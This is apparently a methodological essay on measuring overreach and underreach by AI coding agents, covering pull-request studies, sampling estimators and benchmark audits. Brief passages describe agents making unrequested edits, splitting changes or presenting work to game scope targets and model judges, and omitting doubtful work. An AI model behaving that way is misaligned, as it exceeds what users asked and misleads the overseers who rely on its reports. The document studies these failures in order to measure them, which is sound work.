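Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, compared agents within each type of task. They started with AIDev's 100-star subset and kept closed pull requests from projects under either of two common open licences, if someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented before closure. This left 7,156 of 33,596 pull requests. The table shows their acceptance rates alongside Microsoft's for `dotnet/runtime`, which also exclude open pull requests.

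| Task | Pinna and colleagues, to July 2025 | Microsoft, May 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 82.1% | 68.1% |
| Refactoring | 71.2% | 69.7% |
| New features | 66.1% | 64.5% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% | 69.4% |
| Tests | 61.5% | 75.6% |
| Performance | 55.4% | 54.5% |

Tests have the second-lowest rate in the first column and the highest in the second, so a task type doesn't have a fixed difficulty. Some rates are also based on few pull requests. The standard deviation Pinna and colleagues report for performance work implies only about 56.

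A difference in task mix can make equally good agents look unequal. Suppose two agents both have acceptance rates of 82.1 percent for documentation and 66.1 percent for features. One does 70 percent documentation and 30 percent features, and the other does the reverse:

first agent: 0.70 × 82.1 + 0.30 × 66.1 = 77.3 percent

second agent: 0.30 × 82.1 + 0.70 × 66.1 = 70.9 percent

The 6.4-point gap comes entirely from the assignments. To remove it, the analyst *standardises* the rates by applying the same task mix to every agent:

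adjusted rate = the sum, over task types, of (share of the task in the common mix × the agent's rate on that task).

The same formula works for overreach and underreach, which need separate rates for each type of task.

In the real data, however, task mix explains little of the difference between agents' acceptance rates. Pinna and colleagues report how much of each agent's work is features, fixes, documentation and refactoring, which together make up at least three quarters of it. If every agent had the average acceptance rate on each of these tasks, the agents' overall rates on this work would range only from about 68 to 70 percent. Their actual rates across all tasks range from 61.6 percent for Devin to 77.9 percent for Codex. Task mix has little effect because features and fixes, the two largest categories, have almost the same acceptance rate.

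Pinna and colleagues overstate the role of task type when they call it a dominant factor. The 16-point gap between documentation and features is about the same as the overall gap between Codex and Devin. On bug fixes alone, Codex is at 83.0 percent and Devin at 45.6 percent, a gap of 37 points.

Of 64 comparisons between pairs of agents on the same type of task, only six were statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, and five of those concerned bug fixes. Small samples may hide other differences. For example, Claude Code's 92.3 percent for documentation, the highest rate, appears to be 12 of 13 pull requests. The tests also treat pull requests from the same repository as independent, which can make a difference look more certain than it is.

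Stratifying by task can also count scope failures against the wrong type of task, because AIDev's labels describe the submitted pull request, not the task the agent was given. If an agent turns a date fix into a large logging rewrite, a classifier may label the result as refactoring. Labels based on the original request avoid this.

### Who does the delegating

Agent pull requests come disproportionately from insiders. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) studied 317 repositories with both agent and human pull requests. Owners or members launched at least 43.8 percent of the agent pull requests and wrote 27.8 percent of the human ones. The agent figure is a minimum because Russo could not identify who launched a fifth of the agent pull requests. Insiders know the project's unwritten rules and can often merge their own work. Yoshioka and colleagues found that the submitter's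 attributes were the most important group of predictors of merging for both agent and human pull requests.

Experience within a project seems to affect what people delegate to agents more than whether the result is merged. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* compared core developers, roughly the most active fifth, with peripheral ones across 9,427 closed agent pull requests. The acceptance rate was 72.8 percent for core developers and 72.3 percent for peripheral ones. But documentation and tests made up 42.7 percent of core developers' accepted agent work, while peripheral developers' accepted work was spread evenly over bug fixes, features, documentation and tests.

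Core developers also modified more of the pull requests they accepted (28.3 against 23.5 percent) and merged fewer without any automated checks (11.2 against 19.1 percent). Groups with equal acceptance rates can therefore differ in how closely they scrutinize pull requests, and a core developer may be more likely to remove an unrequested change before merging. The sample includes only people who had opened a pull request before January 2025, so it does not cover those who began contributing with an agent's help.

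*Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences. The study split 1,719 agent users into halves by experience, defined as lifetime commits divided by the age of the GitHub account. Pull requests from the less experienced half changed 1.47 times as many files and received 4.52 times as many review comments, and their acceptance rate was 31 percent lower.

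Asdaque and colleagues acknowledge that this measure reflects activity as much as skill. A senior engineer who works mostly in private may count as a novice. Agent use can also raise the score directly. The study excludes bot accounts, so most of its pull requests probably come from Codex, whose commits appear under the developer's name. Someone who merges hundreds of Codex changes into their own project ends up with hundreds of commits, a high acceptance rate and few review comments, regardless of skill.

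In `dotnet/runtime`, where only maintainers could start Copilot, the ten heaviest users had a combined acceptance rate of 69.2 percent and the other 60 had 66.1 percent. Individual rates ranged from the low 30s to the low 80s, and Microsoft links this spread more to the tasks people assigned than to their experience with the tool.

### Change size as cause and consequence

Small changes are usually easier to review, so an agent that receives small jobs may have a higher acceptance rate. In `dotnet/runtime`, the rate was 80.0 percent for changes of 1 to 10 lines and 64.0 percent for 101 to 500 lines, but it rose to 71.9 percent for changes above 1,000 lines. Microsoft thinks this is because the largest changes were carefully specified mechanical jobs, though there were only 32 of them. An adjustment that assumes acceptance falls steadily with size would fit this pattern badly.

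The bigger problem is that adjusting for a pull request's final size, or matching on it, removes part of the overreach being measured. If an agent is asked for a small date fix and also rewrites the logging, the task looks larger than it was.

The analyst can instead estimate the size of the task from the request alone, before looking at the diff. Two annotators might classify each request as local, spread over several files, or project-wide. The analyst can then see whether the agent changed more than the request called for.

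### Closed projects and changing models

Treude and Baltes describe several ways projects now restrict pull requests from outsiders. Ladybird, a web browser project, takes code only from its maintainers, and OpenAI's Codex repository takes no external code. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. On GitHub, a project can now limit open pull requests from outsiders or turn pull requests off altogether.

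These restrictions can change an acceptance rate even if agents and reviewers behave as before. Suppose ten projects each receive 100 agent pull requests. Nine merge 80 each and the strictest merges 30, for an overall rate of 75 percent. If the strictest project disables pull requests, the rate rises to 80 percent. Recorded scope complaints may also fall, if strict maintainers wrote most of them. Automatic closure lowers the acceptance rate, because it adds rejections that aren't based on the code.

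Restrictions on agents probably had little effect on AIDev's results. In data ending in July 2025, Russo found that only 7 of 316 repositories had a written policy on agent contributions in force. Later samples need more care. GitHub's API shows a repository's current settings but not when they changed, so an analyst has to save the settings regularly or reconstruct the dates of changes from announcements and old policy files.

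Agents also change during the sampling period, often under the same name. Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's acceptance rate rose by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, from about 60 to 80 percent. Features became a larger share of its work over the same period, which should have lowered the rate slightly. Because Codex entered the dataset only in May 2025, an overall comparison includes older work from Devin but only newer work from Codex. Restricting all agents to the same 11 weeks narrowed the gap in acceptance rate between Codex and Devin from 16.3 to 11.9 percentage points.

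Better setup can also cause such a rise, as well as a better model. In `dotnet/runtime`, Copilot's acceptance rate was 38.1 percent before the team first gave it instructions and access to the packages it needed, and 69 percent afterwards. Microsoft credits the preparation, not the models. The timing supports this, since the rate had already reached 69.2 percent in June 2025, the month after the first changes, although on only 13 pull requests. But the 69 percent figure covers pull requests up to March 2026, including some by newer models. Reporting rates by month, with the model's name and the dates of any setup changes, makes it easier to separate the effects of the setup and the model.

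### What each remedy leaves uncorrected

Stratifying by task type leaves differences in difficulty within each type. A bug fix may correct a typo or a fault that appears only under heavy load, and developers may give agents the easier ones.

Comparing within repositories matters more for agents than for people. In 280 repositories, Russo found that the variance between repositories in the tendency to reject pull requests was 2.39 times as large for agent work as for human work (interval 1.71 to 3.47). Pooled rates therefore depend heavily on which projects use which agent. Comparing within repositories can't correct for who delegates which tasks inside a project, even when a gap remains, as it does in the odds ratio for follow-up fixes.

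Comparing agents within the same repository also leaves little data. Of the 392 repositories in one of Russo's main analyses, 285 had pull requests from only one agent. *VeeReview* (2026), a study of whether agents' changes come with matching tests, tried to compare agents within repositories across five size bands. Among 62 repositories with several agents, only one agent had enough pull requests in every band, so the researchers could not estimate the effect. Farrag compared comments on pull requests that shared a repository, month, size and group of agents. This removes the effect of shifts in the mix of pull requests, but a scope study should not match on final size.

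Matching pull requests by author does not correct for which tasks each developer gives to the agent, and that choice changes over time. The engineer who wrote Microsoft's account used Copilot's agent for 19 percent of his `dotnet/runtime` pull requests between May and September 2025, and for 77 percent over the next six months. Increasingly, he kept for himself the work he considered unsuitable for the agent. Most of his other pull requests also involved significant AI help, so they are a poor human baseline.

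Before-and-after designs avoid sorting individual tasks into agent and human groups, because they measure everything that happens in a project. The usual method is *difference-in-differences*:

effect = change in projects that adopt agents − change in similar projects that do not.

If adopters go from 100 to 140 commits a month while non-adopters go from 100 to 110, the estimated effect is 30 commits a month. The method assumes that without agents, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

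*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied this method to projects that adopted agents in different months. It matched 401 projects with no earlier sign of AI tools to 606 controls, and 117 projects that already used AI assistants in their editors to 73 controls. Commits rose by 36 percent and added lines by 77 percent in the first group, but neither changed significantly in the second. Code complexity rose in both groups, by 35 and 43 percent respectively.

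Some of that increase may have other causes. In the projects that already used editor assistants, complexity was significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu call such results concerning, though they saw no sustained trend before adoption. They also included only projects with at least ten agent pull requests. This excludes projects that tried an agent briefly and gave up, so the average effect of trying one may be smaller than they estimate. The main limitation for measuring scope is that the design can't show whether the extra code was requested.

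A project's human contributors may also change after it adopts agents. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) uses a similar design to study changes in their number, composition and behavior. If the composition changes, human work from before and after adoption comes from different groups of people.

### When developers avoid random assignment

Random assignment is the most direct way to correct for selection. A developer describes a task and is then randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI for it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began such an experiment in August 2025 to measure working time, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in their own open-source projects.

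Selection bias was again a problem in METR's study because developers could hold back tasks before they were randomly assigned. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part at all for the same reason, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. After assignment, some participants were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

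The returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, since the missing tasks were those where developers expected AI to help most. A reanalysis on a discussion forum, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), deliberately assumes large benefits for the missing tasks and developers and arrives at 20 percent, which its author doesn't present as a best guess.

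The direction of the bias is less clear for scope. Developers may withhold long, tedious jobs, where an agent has more chances to leave something out, or familiar jobs that it does reliably. Some of METR's participants also said that they produced different amounts of documentation or tests when they could use AI, which complicates a study of working time but is part of the outcome in a study of scope.

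A randomised scope study would need a written request and a list of required work before each task is randomly assigned. It should count unfinished tasks and record how many tasks developers withheld. Its results would still apply only to work that developers were willing to do with or without an agent. neulab's *OpenHands PR Arena* compares agents with each other using paired pull requests. Giving two agents the same task removes differences in assignment, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

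### How merged-only samples create a difference

Researchers often compare only merged changes, since only these enter the project. This is reasonable for measuring the effect on the code, but it can lead to wrong conclusions about how agents and people behave.

Suppose agents and people each open 1,000 pull requests, and 200 in each group overreach. Maintainers distrust agents, so they stop half of the agents' overreaching changes but only a tenth of the people's. They merge everything else. The overreach rates among merged changes are

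agents: 100 ÷ 900 = 11.1 percent

people: 180 ÷ 980 = 18.4 percent.

People now appear to overreach far more often than agents, although both behaved identically. If maintainers trusted agents more than people, agents would appear to overreach more often.

In Microsoft's data, maintainers reverted 3 of Copilot's 535 merged pull requests (0.6 percent) and 33 of the 4,251 others (0.8 percent), a difference that Microsoft notes is not statistically meaningful. More data would not make the two groups equivalent, because maintainers had merged 67.9 percent of Copilot's decided pull requests and 85.0 percent of the others. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' comparison of bug rates has the same limitation, because it also covers only merged pull requests.

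Merged agent changes may also contain substantial human work. In `dotnet/runtime`, people pushed commits to 52.3 percent of Copilot's merged pull requests, while someone other than the author pushed commits to 10.3 percent of the merged pull requests written by people. To compare the agent's own behavior with people's, an analyst should sample from all submitted pull requests, including rejected ones, and judge the first complete version of each.

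## Estimating overreach and underreach with a hand-checked sample

Review comments, trimmed lines, reverts and follow-up fixes each miss some scope failures and pick up problems unrelated to scope. A team can still use them to sort changes into a group where overreach is likely and a group where it is rare. By hand-checking a random sample from each group, the team can estimate the overreach rate for all its changes, including those with none of these signals.

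### Fixing the request before reading the diff

Two annotators first read the request as it stood when the agent began, and write down what it requires and any limits it sets. They open the first complete version of the agent's change only after this step, because someone who has already seen a new logging module may find a reason for it in the request. Each annotator decides separately whether the change overreached and whether it underreached, without knowing the other's answers or whether the change was flagged.

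The people checking the sample should also record how explicitly each request set its limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark paper on out-of-scope actions, warns that writing the authorised scope into the prompt changes the agent's task from inferring boundaries to matching text. Two teams' rates are therefore hard to compare if only one team spells out what the agent must leave alone.

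### A worked example with 1,000 merged changes

Suppose agents wrote 1,000 merged changes, of which 150 carry at least one scope signal, such as a complaint in review or a partial revert. The annotators check random samples from both groups:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 150 | 850 |
| Checked | 75 | 100 |
| Overreach found | 30 (40%) | 5 (5%) |
| Estimated overreach in the group | 60 | 42.5 |
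| Changes that each checked one represents | 2 | 8.5 |

Dividing all 35 cases by all 175 checked changes gives 20 percent, which is far too high because the sample contains a disproportionate number of flagged changes. Weighting each group by its share of the 1,000 corrects this:

0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 10.25 percent.

For the margin of error, let *W* be a group's share of all changes, *N* its size, *n* the number checked and *p* the share found to overreach. The variance of the estimate is the sum over both groups of

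*W*² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*n* − 1) × (1 − *n* ÷ *N*).

This comes to 0.000036 for the flagged group and 0.000306 for the unflagged group. The square root of their sum is 1.85 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval is 10.25 ± 3.6, or 6.6 to 13.9 percent. The last factor in the formula applies if the team wants the rate for these 1,000 changes only. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, distinguishes this from estimating a rate for a wider population. Dropping the factor gives a rough interval for the wider population of 6.2 to 14.3 percent.

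The unflagged group contributes 89 percent of the variance. One more case of overreach among the 100 unflagged changes would raise the estimate by 0.85 points, while one more among the 75 flagged changes would raise it by 0.2. Doubling the unflagged sample to 200 would narrow the margin of error from 3.6 to 2.5 points if the rate stayed at 5 percent. Checking the other 75 flagged changes instead would narrow it only to 3.4.

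The flags caught about 60 of the estimated 102.5 overreaching changes, or 59 percent. This figure is much less certain than the overall rate. The annotators found overreach in 5 of the 100 unflagged changes they checked, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 11 percent among all unflagged changes. The share caught could therefore be between 39 and 78 percent. If the annotators had found no overreach, the formula would give the unflagged group a variance of zero, even though up to 3 percent of its changes, about 25, could still overreach.

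A team can't estimate how many scope failures its flags miss unless it also checks a sample of unflagged pull requests. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) reports an audit of 100 model-written repairs with unusually large edits. Of the 96 that could be decided, 79 contained unnecessary edits and 17 were valid alternative fixes. This supports using the paper's size measure as a flag, but the audit doesn't show how many smaller repairs also contained unnecessary edits, because it didn't include them.

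Clustering by repository and disagreement between annotators can each introduce errors larger than the calculated margin. In the *VeeReview* data, intervals that ignore clustering are 1.8 to 7.3 times too narrow. Resampling whole repositories many times and recalculating the estimate each time gives a more realistic interval. If a second annotator found 36 cases among the flagged changes and nine among the unflagged ones, the estimate would be 14.85 percent instead of 10.25, and most of the difference would come from four unflagged changes.

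### Hard cases for the annotators

Most changes in an ordinary bug-fix commit don't fix the bug. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020), for which four people labelled each line, reports that only 17 to 32 percent of changes contribute to the fix. In production code alone, the share is 66 to 87 percent. The participants actively disagreed about roughly 11 percent of lines. In *HaPy-Bug* (2025), where three annotators labelled each line, under a third of lines belonged to the fix. Annotators should therefore ask whether the requested work or the project's rules required a line, not whether the line itself fixes anything.

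To identify necessary side work, annotators can use the rule in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), which excuses edits that the requested code "mechanically" requires, namely the imports it uses, the helper functions it calls and the types it refers to. Under this rule, an agent could make an unrequested logging module look necessary by calling it from `parse_date`, so annotators should also ask whether the repair could have worked without the call.

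The definition of "needed" can reverse a comparison between agents and developers. When Goel and colleagues used tests alone, a third of developers' code blocks looked unneeded. That share fell to 3 percent when they also counted a block as needed if removing it changed the program's behavior in the same way as removing the developer's patch. Agents' share of needed code was 2.3 points higher than developers' under the first definition and 4.5 points lower under the second.

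Annotators can mark overreach that the maintainer likes as welcome, so that readers can recalculate the rate without it. Added tests should have a separate mark, because they made up 61 percent of the extra edits that Goel and colleagues found on a benchmark of Python issues. In a subset of the patches, the added tests caught 68 percent of deliberately inserted bugs, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46 percent.

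Some requests exist only in a chat. The annotators can ask the developer for the conversation, or for an account of the request if the change is recent. They can't use a description that the agent wrote afterwards instead. If they can't recover the request, the change should stay in the sample as unknown. Suppose ten of the 100 unflagged changes are unknown and five of the other 90 overreach. The overall rate then lies between 10.25 and 18.75 percent, before any sampling error, depending on how many of the ten overreach.

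Scope can also change during review. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a two-stage procedure that suits this problem. An auditor first reads only what the agent knew before a new requirement arrived and writes down up to three likely next requests, then looks at the actual requirement. The procedure separates evidence that hints at a general direction from evidence that supports the exact behavior. Annotators can likewise record when each request was made in a pull request and judge each version only against the requests made by then. If the maintainer first mentions a feature in review, its absence is not underreach in the first version, but it is in the final version if the agent ignored her.

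A reviewer's question may not be a request. In a case from *Adversarial Review* (2026), a system in which AI models review each other's work, the task was to add one option to a table writer. The reviewing model asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The coding agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing setting, and its patch failed the tests. A simpler patch written without the review had passed. Annotators need a rule for such cases, for example that a question extends the scope only if someone with authority over the task confirms it.

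### Why underreach needs a list of required items

A diff doesn't show work that the agent left out, such as the repair to `parse_datetime` in the half fix. Before opening the diff, the annotators should search the project as it stood when the agent began and list what the request required. For the date bug, the list has four items, a repair and a test for each of the two functions. The annotators then mark each item as done, missing, already done elsewhere or no longer wanted.

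A change underreaches if at least one item is missing. The share of items missing is also worth reporting, because it distinguishes an agent that skips one item of twenty from one that skips three of four. Both figures depend on how finely the annotators divide the work, since a longer list gives an agent more chances to fail. The two annotators should therefore agree on the list before either judges the change.

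The margin of error will often be wider for underreach than for overreach, because omissions leave fewer traces. If the annotators in the example find underreach in 15 of the 75 flagged changes and 12 of the 100 unflagged ones, the estimated underreach rate is 13.2 percent, with an interval from about 8 to 18 percent. The flags caught only 23 percent of the underreach cases.

### Correcting an imperfect classifier

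The flags are a crude classifier, and a language model that compares requests with diffs is a more elaborate one. The earlier correction for review comments labelled by a model is a form of the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, published in 1978. Its usual form uses *sensitivity*, another name for recall, and *specificity*, which is one minus the false-positive rate:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

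In the worked example, sensitivity is 58.5 percent and specificity is 90 percent. Entering them with the flagged share of 15 percent returns 10.25 percent, which adds nothing because all the figures come from the same labels. The formula becomes useful for a later batch that nobody has checked. If 200 of the next 1,000 changes carry a flag, the estimate is

(0.20 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.585 + 0.90 − 1) = 20.6 percent.

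A five-point rise in flags has doubled the estimated overreach. But the same 200 flags would appear with no increase in overreach if reviewers had only become fussier, wrongly flagging 15.6 percent of in-scope changes instead of 10 percent. The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is a poor assumption when flags depend on reviewers' habits.

The denominator also matters. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting it before trusting any corrected figure, because small values magnify every error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance as

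[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *m*₀ + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)²,

where *p* is the flagged share of *n* changes, *t* the corrected share, *s* the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ overreaching changes, and *c* the specificity measured on *m*₀ others. When changes cluster by repository, resampling is safer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples whole papers together with the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, and a scope audit could do the same with repositories.

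The model's labels often don't improve the estimate. A condition derived by Lee and colleagues implies that, at an overreach rate of about 10 percent, a model needs roughly 93 percent sensitivity and specificity before this correction beats using the same human labels alone, even if model labels are free. None of the seven models they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

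### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts from the model's average and corrects it by the model's average error on a random sample that people have checked:

estimate = model average over all changes + average of (human label − model label) in the checked sample.

Mozer shows that this is the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians have used since the 1970s. A newer version, PPI++, lets the analyst choose how much weight, λ, to give the model:

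estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (model average over all changes − model average in the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. When the model has labelled every change, the best λ is the covariance of the human and model labels divided by the variance of the model labels.

Suppose a model marks 140 of 1,000 changes as overreach. People check a random 200, including 28 that the model marked, and find 18 overreaching changes, 12 of them among the 28. The model made 16 false alarms and six misses in this sample, so the prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimate is 14 percent + (6 − 16) ÷ 200 = 9 percent. The human labels alone also give 9 percent, with a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. Ordinary PPI widens the margin to 4.1 points, because a mediocre model adds noise when overreach is rare. PPI++, which weights the model's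 labels by a factor λ, narrows the margin to 3.1 points at the best λ, 0.39.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples if the hand-checked sample is random. Lee and colleagues point out that PPI is biased when the human labels come from an older batch with a different true rate, while Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased as long as the model's errors depend only on the true label. A team that labels a fresh sample each time should therefore prefer PPI++.

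Comparing agents with people requires separate human labels for each group. If a model overstates overreach by five points for agents and one point for people, a pooled correction leaves a false gap of four points, and Mozer shows that more labels don't shrink it. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, applying the same correction to two models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

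Simple stratification may capture most of the benefit. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combined PPI with stratification. But in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that once they had sorted items into ten groups by the model's score, adding the best linear correction reduced the squared error by only 1 to 5 percent. They recommend sampling each group in proportion to its size and averaging the human labels.

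They also tried giving fewer labels to groups where the model's predictions seemed certain. Across 19 systems, the effect ranged from halving the squared error to raising it by 72 percent. In the worst case, the model rated a group of answers as almost certainly well supported, so the group's quota fell from 25 labels to five, although people rejected 23 percent of its answers. A scope audit would run the same risk if it sampled very few unflagged changes because of a model's high-confidence predictions that they had no scope failures.

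No formula can correct for unreliable human labels. In *VeeReview*, two raters judged whether pull requests contained suitable tests and other checks, and their kappa was only 0.154. The model's verdicts matched their settled labels in 4 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the question, below the 80 percent target set in advance. Repeating identical runs changed a quarter of the model's verdicts. A team with results like these should rewrite its instructions and label again before estimating anything.

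### What to report

| Item | What another team needs |
|---|---|
| Population | Agents, repositories and dates, and whether it includes rejected changes |
| Request | Where it came from, how explicit its limits were, and how many were missing |
| Version judged | First complete version, merged version or both |
| Flags | The exact rules and the number of changes in each group |
| Sample | The number checked per group, the weights and the random seed |
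| Annotation | Instructions, required-item lists, and labels before and after discussion |
| Agreement | Kappa and each annotator's rate, separately for overreach and underreach |
| Model labels, if used | Model version, prompt, sensitivity and specificity by group, and stability across reruns |
| Result | Both rates with intervals, the unit of resampling, and bounds for unknown cases |

If the code is public, the labels should be too, because another team may want to apply a different rule to tests or to extras that were welcome.

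### How targets could distort the numbers

A team with a target for these rates can easily meet it by splitting changes. If 100 of 1,000 changes overreach and developers split each of the other 900 in two, the rate falls from 10 to 5.3 percent even though the code is the same. An agent could also submit the logging rewrite as a separate pull request with an accurate description, so that it appears to be in scope. Grouping all the pull requests for each original request and counting them as one unit prevents both.

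Measures that search for revert messages miss silent reverts. A stratified audit handles them better because an overreaching change that loses its flag moves to the unflagged group, where annotators may still sample it. If half of the 60 flagged cases in the example lost their flags this way, the estimate would still be right on average, but its margin of error would grow from 3.6 to 4.5 points.

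Developers can also write requests so broad that nothing falls outside them, which is one reason to record how explicit each request was. If a model does the scoring, an agent may score higher by presenting its work well. In *VeeReview*, agents' pull requests linked an issue more than twice as often as people's. Adjusting for linked issues, included tests and size removed 34 to 60 percent of the agents' apparent advantage.

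Setting a target only for overreach rewards an agent for leaving out anything doubtful, including the second date function. Adding a target for underreach removes that incentive only if the annotators write the list of required items. If an agent or developer writes the list, they can leave off whatever is unfinished.

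## Setting field records beside benchmark results

A hand-checked sample depends on recoverable requests, and each change in it happened only once. A *benchmark* avoids both problems by giving every agent the same written tasks in a copy of a repository. It grades the results automatically, usually with hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified, long the most widely used, has 500 tasks built from issues that 12 open-source Python projects had already fixed.

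Hidden tests are better at catching underreach than overreach. In the date-parsing example, the half fix fails a test that gives `parse_datetime` a European date, but the logging rewrite passes if it breaks nothing the tests cover. Human reviewers tend to miss underreach more often than overreach.

### Asking maintainers about patches that passed

In March 2026, METR published a study of how far benchmark scores agree with maintainers' judgment. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) judged 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They said whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, without being told who or what had written it. METR counted patches that failed the tests as refused. In a side check of such patches on 27 tasks, the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one task.

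The maintainers also judged 47 patches written by people that the projects had merged months or years earlier, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR divided the models' merge rates by this baseline, so a model with a raw rate of 34 percent scores 50 percent. This adjustment reduced the average gap by which merge rates fell below the automated scores from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

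The standard error of 2.7 points leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 patches, the true baseline could be from about 54 to 80 percent, which would put the gap between roughly 15 and 29 points. In the baseline, maintainers refused about a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted, so a single merge decision in field data is a noisy measurement, although some standards may have changed since the original merges.

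The maintainers' main reason for each refusal was that the patch didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was too low in quality. None of these categories is specific to scope. "Breaks other code" covers overreach only when the extra edits do damage. A patch that doesn't solve the problem may be incomplete or just wrong, and low quality includes both wordy code and poor style. METR also deleted stray debugging files from the patches and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which hid possible scope failures and probably narrowed the gap.

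METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. The models are also old, dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year over that period, but METR considers this weak evidence, and we can infer little from it about the models of late 2026.

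### When the tests get the scope wrong

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores two weeks before METR's study appeared. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. In 18.8 percent of the audited tasks, the tests checked for functionality that the description never mentioned. One task came from a pull request that fixed three issues in a mathematics library, but the description covered only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two, so the benchmark penalised them for staying in scope.

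The audit also found that every leading model tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. A benchmark can then reward a model for remembered work that nobody requested. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had added it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. In 9.4 percent of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an agent that underreached could pass with an incomplete fix.

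### Removing pieces of a patch

If an agent adds a harmless logging rewrite to a patch, ordinary tests won't flag it. Removing the rewrite and rerunning the tests can show that they pass without it. Goel and colleagues applied this check, block by block, to 7,660 agent patches that had passed their tests.

The paper illustrates the method with a date parser that should return nothing for an empty string but raises an error instead. An agent's patch contains four blocks: a type check, a debugging message, a renamed variable and the fix. Only removing the fix makes a test fail, so only one of the four blocks is needed.

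The agents' patches came from 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, all running in GitHub's command-line agent. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11.3 percent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 13.6 percent in a developer's patch. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages, the averages were 20.3 percent for agents and 21.5 percent for developers. These figures exclude added tests and documentation.

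The averages give every patch equal weight, and a patch with only one block of code counts as fully needed by definition. When all the blocks on SWE-bench Verified are pooled, the unneeded share is much higher, at 3,987 of 15,191 blocks, or 26 percent. Neither figure is the share of patches that overreach. If 100 patches have two blocks each and 22 of the 200 blocks are unneeded, between 11 and 22 patches contain unneeded code.

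The earlier finding that agents fall behind developers under a stricter definition of "needed" also requires some caution, because that definition uses the developer's patch as its reference and so favors developers. When Goel and colleagues instead counted every block that changed the program's behavior as needed, agents scored slightly higher than developers (97.8 percent against 97.0 percent).

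Comparisons between models are more informative. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 solved similar shares of the SWE-bench Verified tasks (81.4 and 80.6 percent), but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per solved task and Claude left 0.34. Pass rates don't show this difference, and field data couldn't isolate it because people give different models different tasks.

Goel and colleagues then asked models to justify every block of a finished patch and drop those they couldn't justify. In most cases the model checked its own patch. About 66 percent of the dropped blocks were unneeded by the stricter definition, but the models found only 35.5 percent of all such blocks. Goel and colleagues didn't test why the models missed the rest. One plausible reason is that the agents wrote most of the unneeded blocks as part of the fix itself, so a model asked to justify one can probably produce a reason.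 Of the 3,987 unneeded blocks, 83 percent were written this way, and only 154 were forgotten debugging work.

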